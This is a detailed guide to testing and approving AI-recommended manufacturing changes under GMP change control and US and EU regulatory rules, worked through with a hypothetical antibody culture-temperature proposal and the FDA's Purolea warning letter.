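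The draft's "no decrease" rule requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. For visual inspection, it can measure how many defective vials its inspectors catch. A baseline for recommendations is harder to set because the existing process consists of engineers proposing changes. Suppose the company's records show that 12 of 20 such proposals succeeded, a rate of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a model whose recommendations succeeded half the time could be better or worse than the engineers.

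The draft's independence rules keep test data away from the people who build the model. The company must either set the data aside before training starts or collect them after training ends, and it must control and log access to them. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If a company is too small to arrange this, those staff should work alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

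The company must also record how many times it uses the test data. If developers try 20 versions of a model on the same batches and keep the one with the smallest error, they will probably overstate its accuracy, because some of its success will be luck.

Test data must represent the full range of the intended use, with enough data in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. Proposal B's intended use includes predicting yield at 31.5 °C, but the batch records contain no data near that temperature, so the model could not pass a proper test without new experiments.

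The draft also requires companies to record which inputs contributed to each output during testing, and to review whether those inputs are relevant. It names SHAP as one technique for this. SHAP estimates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a model predicts 5.3 g/L for a batch when its average prediction is 5.0. SHAP might attribute 0.2 of the difference to nutrient volume and 0.1 to temperature. If it attributed 0.2 to the batch number instead, an expert would have good reason to distrust the model. But SHAP explains the model's prediction, not how the cells behave. If the model's prediction relies on a coincidental correlation with temperature, SHAP will still attribute the predicted gain to temperature.

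Finally, the company should, where applicable, log a confidence score for each prediction and set a threshold below which the model returns "undecided", as the draft suggests for very low scores. With a Gaussian process, the company could reject any prediction with a stated uncertainty above, say, 0.2 g/L. The earlier prediction for 30.5 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.5, would then be undecided.

Until the annex takes effect, EU manufacturers must work from more general rules. Scilife, a software vendor, points to Annex 11 on computerised systems, supported where relevant by Annex 15 on qualification and validation and by ICH Q9(R1).

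### Why these tests are hard for a vendor's language model

The draft would keep language models out of critical work but would let companies apply its testing principles to non-critical uses. A company applying those principles to a vendor's general-purpose model would face several difficulties.

PIC/S expects a company to have and review the records of a model's training, validation and testing, even when a supplier did the work, but vendors of general-purpose models do not usually release records in that detail. The inputs are also difficult to describe. An expert can list the input variables of a regression model and give a range for each, but cannot list the common and rare variations in free text, which may come with any number of attached documents.

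The company can obtain independent test data even though it cannot inspect the vendor's training data, because the draft accepts test data that the company collects after training is complete. Records of batches made after the vendor fixed the model's version would qualify, if nobody has since used them to train it further. The company would need continued access to that version and would have to consider retesting whenever the vendor changed it.

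Feature attribution works less well. For a request of several thousand tokens, a method such as SHAP would return thousands of small contributions to the choice of the next token. An expert could not tell from these whether the model recommended 31.5 °C for a sound reason. A confidence threshold would also be hard to justify, because the company would have to show that low-scoring answers to its own questions are wrong more often.

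A company can avoid most of these difficulties by using the model only to suggest what to study, because the model then has little influence on the decision.

### Past batches and controlled experiments

Batch records can show that cooler batches yielded more, but other conditions may have differed too. Suppose the antibody company buys its nutrient mix from two suppliers. Batches made with one supplier's mix happened to run 0.2 °C cooler on average and yielded 0.05 g/L more, entirely because the mix was better. A regression that left out the supplier would attribute the gain to temperature, at 0.25 g/L per degree of cooling. For a 1.5 °C reduction, it would predict a gain of almost 0.4 g/L, roughly the gain claimed in proposal B, even though temperature had no effect.

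Data scientists can correct the error by adding a column for the supplier, but only if somebody recorded the supplier and they think to include it. A controlled experiment also deals with causes that nobody recorded. Scientists randomly assign bioreactor runs to 33.0 °C or 31.5 °C and keep everything else they can control the same. Other differences, such as the health of the starting cells, are then split between the two temperatures by chance, and the statistical analysis allows for that. The scientists should run both temperatures during the same period. If they compared new runs at 31.5 °C with last year's runs at 33.0 °C, anything else that had changed since then could explain a difference in the results.

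An experiment can also vary several settings together. Cooler cells grow more slowly and may need less food, so the best feed volume at 33.0 °C may be too much at 31.5 °C. Scientists can test each temperature with a high and a low feed volume, which makes four combinations. This design shows whether the effect of temperature depends on feed volume, which they would miss if they changed temperature alone.

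Past batches are still useful. They show how much yield varies when no one has deliberately changed the process, which the company needs to know to plan the experiment. They can also suggest which other conditions to control.

### Prediction outside the range of the data

Even if no hidden cause distorted the records, they would be weak evidence about yield at 31.5 °C. Suppose the company has 100 batches whose average temperatures vary around 33.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and whose yields vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 g/L. A straight line fitted to these batches becomes less certain farther from 33.0 °C. Its slope has a standard error of about 0.25 g/L per degree, so the predicted gain from running 1.5 °C cooler has a standard error of about 0.38 g/L. A predicted gain of 0.4 g/L would have a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 1.15 g/L.

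A controlled experiment with three runs at each of two temperatures would give a narrower interval than that, from −0.17 to 0.97. The company can therefore learn more about proposal B from six runs at well-chosen temperatures than from 100 routine batches.

The calculation also assumes that yield keeps changing at the same rate outside the range of the data. Cells may make more antibody as they cool to 32 °C and less below that, but all the company's past batches cover such a small temperature range that the relationship would look almost straight. The confidence interval allows for random variation between batches but not for an error in this assumption, so the true uncertainty is larger.

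### Why the best of many results looks too good

An AI system that searches many settings can also introduce selection error. The setting with the best result is likely to have benefited from chance, so its result tends to overstate its true performance.

Suppose development scientists try 20 settings, once each, and all of them truly yield 5.0 g/L. With a standard deviation of 0.25 g/L, the best result will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true mean, or 0.47 g/L. The winning setting would appear to yield about 5.47 g/L, which is more than proposal B promises, although it is no better than the others. The effect grows with the number of settings:

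| Settings tried once each | Average apparent gain of the best one, by chance alone (g/L) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.63 |

Bayesian optimisation reduces the error because its model combines results from neighbouring settings, so a single lucky run has less effect. Some error remains because choosing the highest of many predictions still favours those that are too high. An expert reviewing proposal B should therefore ask how many settings the system tried, including any the report omits.

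The remedy is to run the chosen setting again and judge it only on the new results. Earlier runs at 31.5 °C helped to select that temperature, so including them would bias the estimate in its favor. The new study also needs a number of runs fixed in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would again favor lucky results.

### How many runs the yield claim needs

Suppose the company runs the same number of new cultures, *n*, at 33.0 and at 31.5 °C. If *d* is the observed difference in mean yield and *s* is the standard deviation between runs, the confidence interval for the true difference is:

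d ± t × s × √(2/n)

The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table. It is larger for small studies, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of *s*. With three runs at each temperature and a standard deviation of 0.25 g/L, *t* is 2.78 for a 95% interval, and the margin is 2.78 × 0.25 × √(2/3), or 0.57 g/L. For an observed gain of 0.4 g/L, the results are:

| Runs at each temperature | 95% interval for the gain (g/L) |
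|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 to 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.08 to 0.72 |

With three runs, the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 1 g/L, so the experts should not conclude that cooling raises yield. With six runs, the interval excludes zero, which is reasonable evidence of a gain, but the gain could be as small as 0.08 g/L, or 1.6% of the present yield. Managers deciding whether the change is worth the cost of further studies and approvals should consider that figure as well as the headline 8%.

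These intervals are valid only if the runs are independent. If scientists fill all the cold bioreactors from one flask of cells and all the warm ones from another, a difference between the flasks will look like an effect of temperature. Adding more bioreactors filled from the same two flasks would narrow the interval without removing this error.

### Showing that quality stays close enough

The company wants to find a difference in yield, but for most quality attributes it wants to show that any difference is too small to matter, which requires a different test.

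Many antibodies carry sugar chains, some of which lack a sugar called fucose. In certain antibodies, the share of molecules without fucose affects how strongly the medicine activates immune cells, so a large shift in either direction could be a problem. Suppose this share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points and rises by 0.7 points at 31.5 °C. Before the study, the experts set an equivalence margin of 1.5 points, meaning that a shift of up to 1.5 points either way would be acceptable.

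A result of "no significant difference" from an ordinary significance test does not show that quality is unchanged, although it is commonly read that way. The test only shows whether the data rule out a shift of zero. A small study with a lot of variation often cannot rule out zero even when the true shift is large, and a company could make this result more likely by doing fewer runs.

An equivalence test makes the company show that the true shift is smaller than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 1.5 points or more and the other to rule out an equally large fall. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, the combined procedure is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1.5 and 1.5. With the same observed shift of 0.7 points, the conclusion depends on the number of runs:

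| Runs at each temperature | 95% interval for the shift | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the shift | Equivalent within 1.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.66 to 2.06 | No | −0.34 to 1.74 | Not shown |
| 6 | −0.07 to 1.47 | No | 0.07 to 1.33 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.19 to 1.21 | Yes | 0.28 to 1.12 | Yes |

With three runs, the company finds no statistically significant difference, but the shift could still be as large as 1.74 points, which the experts have said they would not accept. This result does not prove that quality has worsened, but it also does not show that quality has stayed close enough to its previous level. With six runs, the company can show that it has. With 12, the difference is statistically significant, which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, and it is still small enough to accept.

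The margin matters as much as the number of runs. With a margin of 1.0 point, the six-run study would have failed on the same data. The experts should base the margin on what is known about the attribute's effect on patients and on how close the present process comes to its limits, and they must set it before they see the results.

The company should also plan for the possibility that the study fails by chance. If the true shift is 0.7 points, a study with six runs at each temperature has only about a 70% chance of passing, while one with ten runs at each has a nearly 90% chance. An antibody also has many quality attributes, and a study with a 90% chance of passing on each of five unrelated attributes has only a 59% chance of passing on all five.

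Batches may vary more at the new temperature, so a few could exceed their limits even if the average moves by less than the margin. The experts should therefore look at the individual results as well as the average.

### From small bioreactors to the production tank

The company would normally do most of these runs in a scale-down model, a small bioreactor system designed to behave like the production tank. It would be too expensive to make a dozen full batches at a temperature that might be harmful.

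Cells in a small bioreactor and a large one may have different conditions even when the temperature displays agree. Suppose a 2-litre vessel and a 10,000-litre production tank have the same proportions. The tank has 5,000 times the volume but only about 290 times the wall area. If both cool through their walls, the tank has about one-seventeenth as much cooling surface per litre, so it will take longer to reach 31.5 °C. Oxygen and nutrients also mix less evenly in a large tank, and carbon dioxide can build up.

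The company should first show that the scale-down model reproduces the present process. It can run the small bioreactors at 33.0 °C and use an equivalence test to compare their results with those of production batches. If the small vessels yield 4.6 g/L and the production tank yields 5.0 g/L, the small vessels may still be useful for estimating the effect of a temperature change. The experts would then need a reason to think the gap stays the same at 31.5 °C, because a good match at the old temperature does not guarantee one at the new.

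Production batches at 31.5 °C are the final check. The company will probably make only a few, and these cannot prove the gain in yield by themselves. If three batches averaged 5.4 g/L with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 4.8 to 6.0 g/L, which includes the present yield. The batches can still show whether the tank behaves as expected from the small bioreactors, whether all quality attributes stay within their limits, and whether the purification steps can handle any new mix of impurities. Because 31.5 °C is outside the registered range, the company must keep these batches off the market unless the regulator allows the change.

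The evidence also has to cover the temperatures the tank will reach. With a setpoint of 31.5 °C, cells may grow at anything from 31.2 to 31.8 °C. If a quality attribute worsens sharply just below 31.5 °C, a study at exactly 31.5 °C could miss it. The company should include runs at 31.2 and 31.8 °C.

Proposal A needs a different study. At the model's estimated rate of about 0.27 g/L per degree, moving the setpoint from 33.0 to 32.7 °C would raise yield by only about 0.08 g/L. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, the company would need about 150 runs at each temperature, more than any development laboratory is likely to do. The experts would probably have to leave the gain unproven and concentrate on whether quality stays within its equivalence margins. They would also need data from 32.4 °C, because the controller could take the tank slightly below the registered range.

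## Taking a recommendation through the company's change control

A company uses its own change control process to decide whether to adopt a recommended change. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide on qualification and validation, assigns the review to qualified people from the relevant disciplines. An AI recommendation goes through the same steps as an engineer's suggestion, but its record needs more detail, and the company must take more care to ensure that reviewers do not rely on the system that made it.

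### The steps and who acts at each

Section 211.100 of the US drug rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations*, requires both the departments concerned and the quality unit to approve changes to production procedures. Chapter 1 of the EU's GMP guide requires companies to evaluate and approve planned changes before implementing them.

Other documents describe the steps. ICH Q9 covers how to assess and control risks to quality. ICH Q10, a companion guideline on quality systems that FDA publishes as guidance, calls for expert teams to evaluate each change and for another evaluation after implementation. PIC/S's *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2021) is a checklist for inspectors that adds no requirements, but companies can use it to see what an inspector will look for.

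| Step | Who usually acts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the proposal | A named employee, who becomes its owner | PIC/S checklist |
| Classify it | The owner suggests a class and the quality unit confirms it | ICH Q9 and Q10; PIC/S checklist |
| Assess its impact | Experts from each affected department, including regulatory affairs | ICH Q9 and Q10; Annex 15 |
| Approve the plan | Heads of the departments concerned, then the quality unit | 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100; EU GMP Chapter 1; Annex 15 |
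| Implement it | Production, engineering and training staff | 21 CFR 211.100; the approved plan |
| Check its effectiveness | The owner and experts, with the quality unit reviewing their findings | ICH Q10; Annex 15 |
| Close the record | The quality unit | PIC/S checklist |

The US rules name the quality unit only for approval. The other assignments are common practice, and companies vary them.

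Annex 15 is optional for the antibody tank because the tank makes an active ingredient. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) proposes to make it mandatory for manufacturers of active ingredients. The proposal follows the discovery of cancer-causing impurities in a group of blood-pressure medicines. Regulators traced the impurities partly to companies' poor knowledge of their own processes. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026), the final text is not due until April 2028.

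### What an AI-originated request must record

PIC/S inspectors expect a company to document what prompted a change and the evidence for it. If an AI system prompted it, another person should be able to reconstruct how the recommendation arose. None of these rules and guidelines gives a list of contents for such a record, but a useful one would include at least the following:

| Entry | Example for proposal B | What a reviewer can learn from it |
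|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Gaussian process, version 7 | Whether a later version still gives the same answer |
| Input data | 24 runs in small bioreactors, listed by number | What the system never saw, such as purification results |
| Objective or prompt | Maximise yield, with no limits on quality attributes | What the system had no reason to avoid |
| Alternatives rejected | 18 other temperatures, with their results | How much of the predicted gain may be luck |
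| Stated uncertainty | 5.4 g/L, with a standard deviation of 0.15 | Whether the prediction is precise enough to act on |
| Owner | A named process engineer | Who will answer questions about the proposal |

If a recommendation came from a language model, the company should keep the whole prompt, any attached documents and the complete answer, because repeating the request later may not produce the same answer.

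The objective deserves particular attention because a reviewer who sees only the recommended temperature and predicted yield might assume the system had accounted for quality.

The owner is the person who adopts the proposal and signs the request. The owner should write the rationale in their own words and be able to defend it without referring to the model's explanation. An engineer whose only justification is that the system recommended 31.5 °C is not ready to submit the request.

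The company also has to decide when a suggestion becomes a proposal. A model that reruns after every batch could produce dozens of suggestions a year, and a formal request for each would overwhelm the quality unit. The company could log all suggestions automatically and open a request only when somebody adopts one. But it should also open a request for any suggestion that points to a hazard, such as a temperature at which impurities rise, even if nobody has adopted it. PIC/S expects companies to justify rejecting a proposal that would reduce a risk to quality or safety, and to manage the risk that remains, which a company can't do if the suggestion sits unread in a log.

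### Classifying proposals A and B

The PIC/S checklist gives "critical, major, minor" as an example of how companies classify changes by risk. Each company writes its own definitions. Suppose the antibody company uses these:

- **Minor:** The change has no plausible effect on a critical quality attribute.
- **Major:** The change alters a critical process parameter, which stays within its registered range.
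- **Critical:** The change could take a critical process parameter outside its registered range.

Proposal B is plainly critical, since 31.5 °C is below the registered lower limit of 32.5 °C.

Proposal A is also critical, although it looks major. The registered range in this example applies to the culture itself, and with the controller's 0.3 °C tolerance the culture could fall to 32.4 °C, which is below that range. A request form that asks only for the new setpoint of 32.7 °C would not show this problem.

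Ordinary temperature variation could take the tank out of the range without any malfunction. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. With a setpoint of 32.7 °C, the culture would be below 32.5 °C about 2.3% of the time, or about five and a half hours over ten days at the lower temperature. The company would have approved a change that made almost every batch depart from its marketing approval.

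An AI system can easily make this mistake if its data contain setpoints but not the controller's tolerance. The assessor should therefore compare the whole operating band with the registered range. With a tolerance of 0.3 °C, the lowest acceptable setpoint is 32.8 °C, or 32.9 °C if the temperature probe could also be wrong by 0.1 °C.

The owner could resubmit proposal A at 32.8 °C, which would make it a major change if the probe is accurate enough. But at the model's estimated rate of 0.27 g/L per degree, the gain would be only about 0.05 g/L, or 1% of the present yield. A controller accurate to 0.2 °C would make 32.7 °C acceptable, but installing one is an equipment change, and engineers would have to test it at its operating limits. The company might reasonably reject proposal A, but it should record the calculation because the model may well recommend 32.7 °C again after the next batch.

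Even a setpoint of 32.8 °C would have to go through change control. Under ICH Q10, a company must internally evaluate even a move within a design space, meaning the combinations of settings that it has shown to give acceptable quality and a regulator has approved. Such a move does not count as a change for the purposes of the approval file. Whether a regulator must approve a change depends on separate filing categories, not on the company's internal class for it.

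Proposals A and B end up in the same class, although B needs far more work. PIC/S expects the effort and formality of the assessment to match the risk, so the class should set the minimum assessment and the experts should add to it where necessary.

### Assessing the impact

The European Commission asks companies to consider how a change would affect product quality, documents, validation, regulatory status, calibration, maintenance and any other system. For proposal B, the experts might find the following:

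- **Product.** The analysts need results at the new temperature for every critical quality attribute.
- **Validation.** The existing evidence covers temperatures near 33 °C. The company cannot fill the gap by having an AI system analyse old batches, because Annex 15 no longer accepts validation based on past production.
- **Equipment.** Engineers must confirm that the cooling system can bring 10,000 litres down to 31.5 °C quickly enough. They must also reset any alarm that sounds below 32.5 °C.
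- **Purification.** At 5.4 g/L, the tank would produce 54 kg of antibody instead of 50 kg. If the purification equipment can handle only 52 kg per batch, the extra yield will cause a problem downstream.
- **Documents and training.** The master production record, sampling plan and alarm instructions all need new values, and operators need training before they use them.
- **Filings.** Regulatory staff must identify every country where the approval file states the old range.

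PIC/S also expects companies to assess the combined effect of changes that are in progress at the same time. Suppose another AI model has recommended a richer nutrient feed, and each proposal is safe on its own. Cooler cells consume fewer nutrients, so unused nutrients could build up if the company made both changes. Someone needs to compare all open change requests, including those from other departments.

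A simple list of effects may be enough for a minor change. A major or critical change needs a more formal risk assessment, in which the team considers what could go wrong, how likely and how harmful it would be, and which controls would prevent or detect it.

### Why different people should propose, assess and approve

People who propose a change usually believe in it and may overlook evidence against it. An assessor who had no part in the proposal is more likely to notice what it left out. The approver then decides whether the assessment was thorough enough, and should have no stake in how much the factory produces.

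The US rules protect the last of these separations by requiring the quality unit's approval. ICH Q10 calls for expert teams from several areas, which supports an independent assessment, but it does not forbid the proposer from joining them. In a small company, the engineer who proposes a change may be the only person who understands the equipment. The team can still ask that engineer for facts and have someone else write the conclusions.

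Much of this protection disappears if the same AI system drafts both the proposal and the impact assessment. Suppose 10% of proposals overlook an important effect, and an independent assessor misses 20% of those omissions. Only 2% of proposals would then reach the approver with the omission. If one system drafts both documents from the same data, it will probably omit the same effect from each, and the figure could approach 10%. The approver might also mistake the agreement between the two documents for confirmation.

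For proposal B, a system without purification data could recommend 31.5 °C and then write an assessment that omitted the 52 kg limit, even if the assessment was well organised and accurate on every subject it covered. Opening a new session with the same language model would not solve the problem, and another vendor's model might not either, because it may have been trained on much of the same text.

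A safer method is for the experts to list the likely effects themselves, using the company's standard form, before they read any AI draft. They can then use the AI system to look for effects they missed. Dismissing an irrelevant suggestion takes a few minutes, but if they relied on an AI draft that left out an effect, they might not notice until a batch failed.

### Approving, implementing and closing the change

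A change like proposal B often needs two internal approvals. The first lets production make validation batches at 31.5 °C under a written plan, while the company holds the product. The second puts the revised master production record into effect, after the experts have reviewed the results and any regulator whose agreement is required has given it. Under Annex 15, reviewers should confirm from the supporting data that the company has demonstrated the change's impact before they give final approval.

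Annex 15 generally accepts three consecutive batches as a minimum for validation, although companies must justify the number they choose. PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), which took effect on 1 October, is not legally binding. According to GMP Publishing's *PIC/S* (2026), the recommendations treat the reference to three batches as a transitional provision and call for a number based on science and risk. A company that has never run its tank at 31.5 °C would have trouble justifying three batches by custom alone.

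The company might want to sell the first batches before it finishes validation, to recover some of the cost. Annex 15 allows this only in exceptional circumstances, where the benefit to the patient strongly outweighs the risk. An 8% increase in yield would not normally qualify, though a shortage of the medicine might.

The team should decide how it will judge the change before anyone makes it. One measure that the PIC/S checklist mentions is Ppk, a process performance index. For an attribute with only an upper limit, it is:

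Ppk = (upper limit − mean) / (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose clumped molecules must not exceed 2.0% of the antibody. At 33.0 °C, batches average 1.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a Ppk of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. At 31.5 °C, they average 1.25% with a standard deviation of 0.25, and Ppk falls to 0.75 / 0.75, or 1.0. The average rises by only 0.15 percentage points, but if the results follow a normal distribution, the expected failure rate rises from about 3 batches in a million to about 1 in 740. PIC/S expects a change not to increase process variability, so the team would have to explain this result even if every batch so far had passed. The team would also need more than a few batches to estimate Ppk with any precision.

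Before closing the record, the quality unit confirms that the change met its objectives, or that the team has justified any shortfall and assessed the remaining risks. If the extra yield never appears, the company may want to return to 33.0 °C, which would be another change. The company should also record the outcome beside the AI system's original prediction. After 20 or 30 such records, it will have some evidence of how often the system's recommendations succeed.

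### Emergency changes, temporary changes and disguised changes

Neither section 211.100 nor the change-control chapter of Annex 15 exempts urgent changes. Suppose the tank's cooling unit fails on a Saturday night and the culture warms to 33.9 °C. This is an unplanned deviation, which staff must record and justify. If engineers then connect a different type of cooling unit to save the batch, they have changed the equipment, and that change is still subject to change control.

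A company can prepare for this by writing an emergency procedure. A quality manager on call could approve the minimum action needed, and the experts would complete the full assessment within a few days while the company held the batch. An AI recommendation to increase yield would never justify using the procedure. If an AI system recommended a way to rescue the batch, the manager on call would still have to approve it.

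A temporary change needs a set limit, because otherwise it can become the normal process before anyone has assessed it as one. If a shortage forces the company to use another nutrient mix, the change request might allow the substitute for six batches and name the person who will restore the original. The company should also label the data from those batches so that a model does not later attribute the effect of the mix to temperature.

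Some companies record deliberate changes as deviations because the deviation form is quicker to complete. A departure from the approved process is a deviation only if nobody decided on it beforehand, as when an operator enters 32.6 °C by accident. An operator who enters 32.6 °C in the next four batches because an AI assistant recommended it has changed the process without approval, even if each batch has a completed deviation report.

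FDA's *Cosmetic Solutions, LLC* (2024), a warning letter to a Florida manufacturer, describes a similar change to a temperature range. A batch crystallised as staff cooled it towards its target temperature. The firm widened the range for that batch and then for later ones, and added a heating step to one later batch, all without following its change-control procedure.

The firm told FDA that it had revised the procedure and considered the matter closed. FDA disagreed, because the firm had not evaluated how the changes affected the product or checked whether it had altered other products in the same way. The agency asked for an assessment of the whole change-management system, including how the firm would determine whether changes had worked. The case did not involve AI, but an assistant that offers a quick fix during every difficult batch would make it easier to repeat the same mistake.

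The quality unit can catch such changes when it reviews batch records. eCFR's *Production record review* requires it to check every record against the approved written procedures before the company releases the batch. A reviewer who compares several batches is more likely to notice the same "deviation" recurring.

### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the Michigan firm that FDA warned on 2 April 2026, used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. When inspectors visited its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, the owner told them she had used the agents to help the firm comply with FDA's rules.

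FDA found that the firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. It cited section 211.22(c), the rule on the quality unit's approval of procedures and specifications. The quality unit had also failed to ensure that:

- the firm established procedures and followed them;
- someone reviewed batch records before the firm released its products;
- the firm had adequate production and process controls.

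The owner explained that process validation was missing because the AI agent had never told her about it. This suggests that the firm relied on AI both to write its procedures and to find out what the law required of them. No knowledgeable person checked either, so nobody noticed that validation was missing.

The firm had other serious problems besides the insects, the filth and the lack of microbial testing. A loading door led directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm accepted suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and did not adequately test ingredients at risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. FDA also classed two of the firm's products, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

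The firm stopped production, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates. FDA asked the firm how it would verify the quality of those products, and advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation if it planned to resume production.

Lawyers who commented on the letter generally saw it as ordinary enforcement. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that FDA had often acted against companies whose quality units failed to oversee production. He thought this case differed because software had replaced the people who should have exercised judgement. In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, said the problem was that nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents, and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognise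 that they were wrong. She did not think FDA objected to using AI to draft them.

Richardson's point also applies to better-run companies. A signature from the quality unit is worth little if the signer does not understand the subject. For proposal B, the quality unit would need advice from people who know cell culture and purification, regardless of who drafted the request.

### How much review "any output" requires

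FDA told one company, Purolea, that an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, later described the same expectation for manufacturers in general. National Law Review quoted him in May 2026 as saying that an expert must review the output and clear it before the company acts on it.

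Davis's wording suggests a narrow reading of "any output", in which the quality unit need not clear outputs that nobody acts on. A literal reading would be unworkable for some systems. A model that updates its recommended temperature every minute would produce 20,160 outputs during a 14-day culture. Even the optimiser behind proposal B rejected 18 temperatures before recommending one.

It is harder to say how closely the quality unit must examine the outputs that the company does use. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, raise the possibility of a sliding scale, with less review for more reliable tools, but FDA has not endorsed it. They also point out that, without clear guidance, quality staff have good reason to review everything in full, because FDA could hold them responsible for violations.

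An older rule, section 211.68 in the eCFR, gives the sliding scale some support. It requires companies to check computer inputs and outputs for accuracy, and bases the extent and frequency of the checks on the system's complexity and reliability. Language models would not necessarily need less checking, because they are complex and their reliability on a particular task is hard to establish. Because the rule concerns accuracy checks, it does not relax section 211.22, which requires the quality unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect the product.

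The two rules fit together if a company separates approval from checking. The quality unit would approve every AI-originated change to a procedure or specification, however reliable the system had been, but the amount of checking before approval could vary. For proposal B, reviewers should go back to the original experimental records. If an AI tool only copies batch numbers into a form, and the company has tested it thoroughly, they could check a sample of its entries. FDA has not confirmed this reading, which also leaves open how to handle a model that gives advice every minute. The quality unit might approve limits for such a model in advance, but FDA has not said whether that would count as clearing the model's outputs.

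Vernessa Pollard, who chairs the FDA practice at the law firm DLA Piper, told BioSpace that she expected more guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers suggest that FDA could also assess AI tools through a voluntary programme, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same product.

In the meantime, a company needs to be able to show what review it did. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on ISPE's blog, Hubmayr recommends a documented human review with a sign-off traceable to the quality unit. He also advises companies to ask their contract manufacturers where they use AI and how they record their review of its output, since the product's owner remains responsible for the work. If the antibody company decides to check only a sample of some outputs, it should first add the sampling rule and the reasons for it to its written change-control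 procedure and get the quality unit's approval.

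## Deciding whether a regulator must approve the change

After the antibody company's quality unit accepts a change, the company may still need a regulator's agreement before it sells anything made that way. Under US and EU rules, this depends on what the company changes and how the change might affect quality, not on whether an engineer or an AI system suggested it. The law firm Arnold & Porter similarly writes in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) that existing manufacturing rules do not specifically address AI, and that a company must justify its use of AI like any other GMP control.

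### US reporting categories

FDA regulates the antibody as a biologic, so the company follows section 601.12 of the US rules (eCFR, *Changes to an approved application*). Most chemical drugs come under section 314.70, which covers changes to an approved new drug application, or NDA (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*). Both sections sort changes by their potential to harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

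| Potential for harm | What the company files | When it may distribute the product | Example from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Prior approval supplement | After FDA approves the supplement | A new cell line |
| Moderate | "Changes being effected in 30 days" supplement (CBE-30) | 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA objects | Similar replacement equipment that leaves operating parameters alone |
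| Moderate, where FDA allows faster notice | "Changes being effected" supplement (CBE-0) | As soon as FDA receives it | A change validated under a protocol that FDA approved earlier |
| Minimal | Entry in the next annual report | At once | A longer expiry period, supported by data from an approved protocol |

A change's category depends on the harm it could do, so good results do not automatically move the change to a lower category. Under the biologics rule, the company must show that a change has no adverse effect before distributing the product, even if the change is minor enough for the annual report. An AI model's confident prediction that quality will stay the same does not lower the category either.

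The US restriction applies to distribution, so the company can make batches at 31.5 °C and hold them while FDA reviews the change.

The company proposes the reporting category, and a wrong choice can be expensive. Within 30 days of receiving a CBE-30 supplement, FDA can tell the company that the change needs prior approval. If FDA disapproves a change after distribution has started, it may order the company to stop distributing the product made with that change. If a biologics company repeatedly breaks the reporting rule, FDA can require it to seek approval for every change.

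### EU variation types

The EU calls a change to a marketing approval a variation. EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework* confirms that an amended regulation has applied since 1 January 2025 and new guidelines since 15 January 2026. The new document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), replaced guidelines from 2013. It describes three main types:

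| Type | Which changes | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| IA | Listed minor changes that meet set conditions | Make the change, then notify the authorities within 12 months, or immediately for some changes |
| IB | Minor changes that fit neither of the other types | Notify the authorities first, then wait 30 days from the start of the procedure |
| II | Changes that may significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy | Obtain approval before making the change |

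For a Type IB change, the authority first takes up to seven days to check that the notification is valid and in the right category. If it does not respond within the next 30 days, the company may treat the change as accepted. For a Type IA change, the authority reviews the notification after the company has made the change, and the company must stop using the change if the authority rejects it.

A Type IA notification can rarely be used to adjust an antibody process. A change to the process for a biological active substance qualifies as minor only if it leaves all manufacturing parameters as they were, including the non-critical ones. If an AI system recommends a stirring speed outside what the approval file allows, the company would normally have to file at least a Type IB notification.

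A Type IA process change also must not result from an unexpected event in manufacturing or from a safety or quality issue. If a model recommended a change because impurities were rising, the company could not use this route. The same would apply if an analyst had noticed the rise.

### Filing proposals A and B

Proposal B needs prior approval in both markets. The new temperature is outside the registered range and could alter critical quality attributes.

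The biologics rule does not list culture temperature among its examples of major changes, but the list is not exhaustive. The corresponding list for chemical drugs includes manufacturing changes that may affect the active ingredient's impurities or its physical, chemical or biological properties, and a similar concern applies to the antibody. In the EU, proposal B fits the Commission's description of a major process change, which is classified as Type II.

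The US supplement must contain a detailed description of the change, the studies and their data, and the relevant validation protocols and results. The company therefore cannot file only the optimiser's prediction and supply the evidence later. Under its user-fee commitments for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, FDA aims to act within four months on 90% of manufacturing supplements that need prior approval. Some reviews take longer because FDA can meet this target by sending a list of deficiencies.

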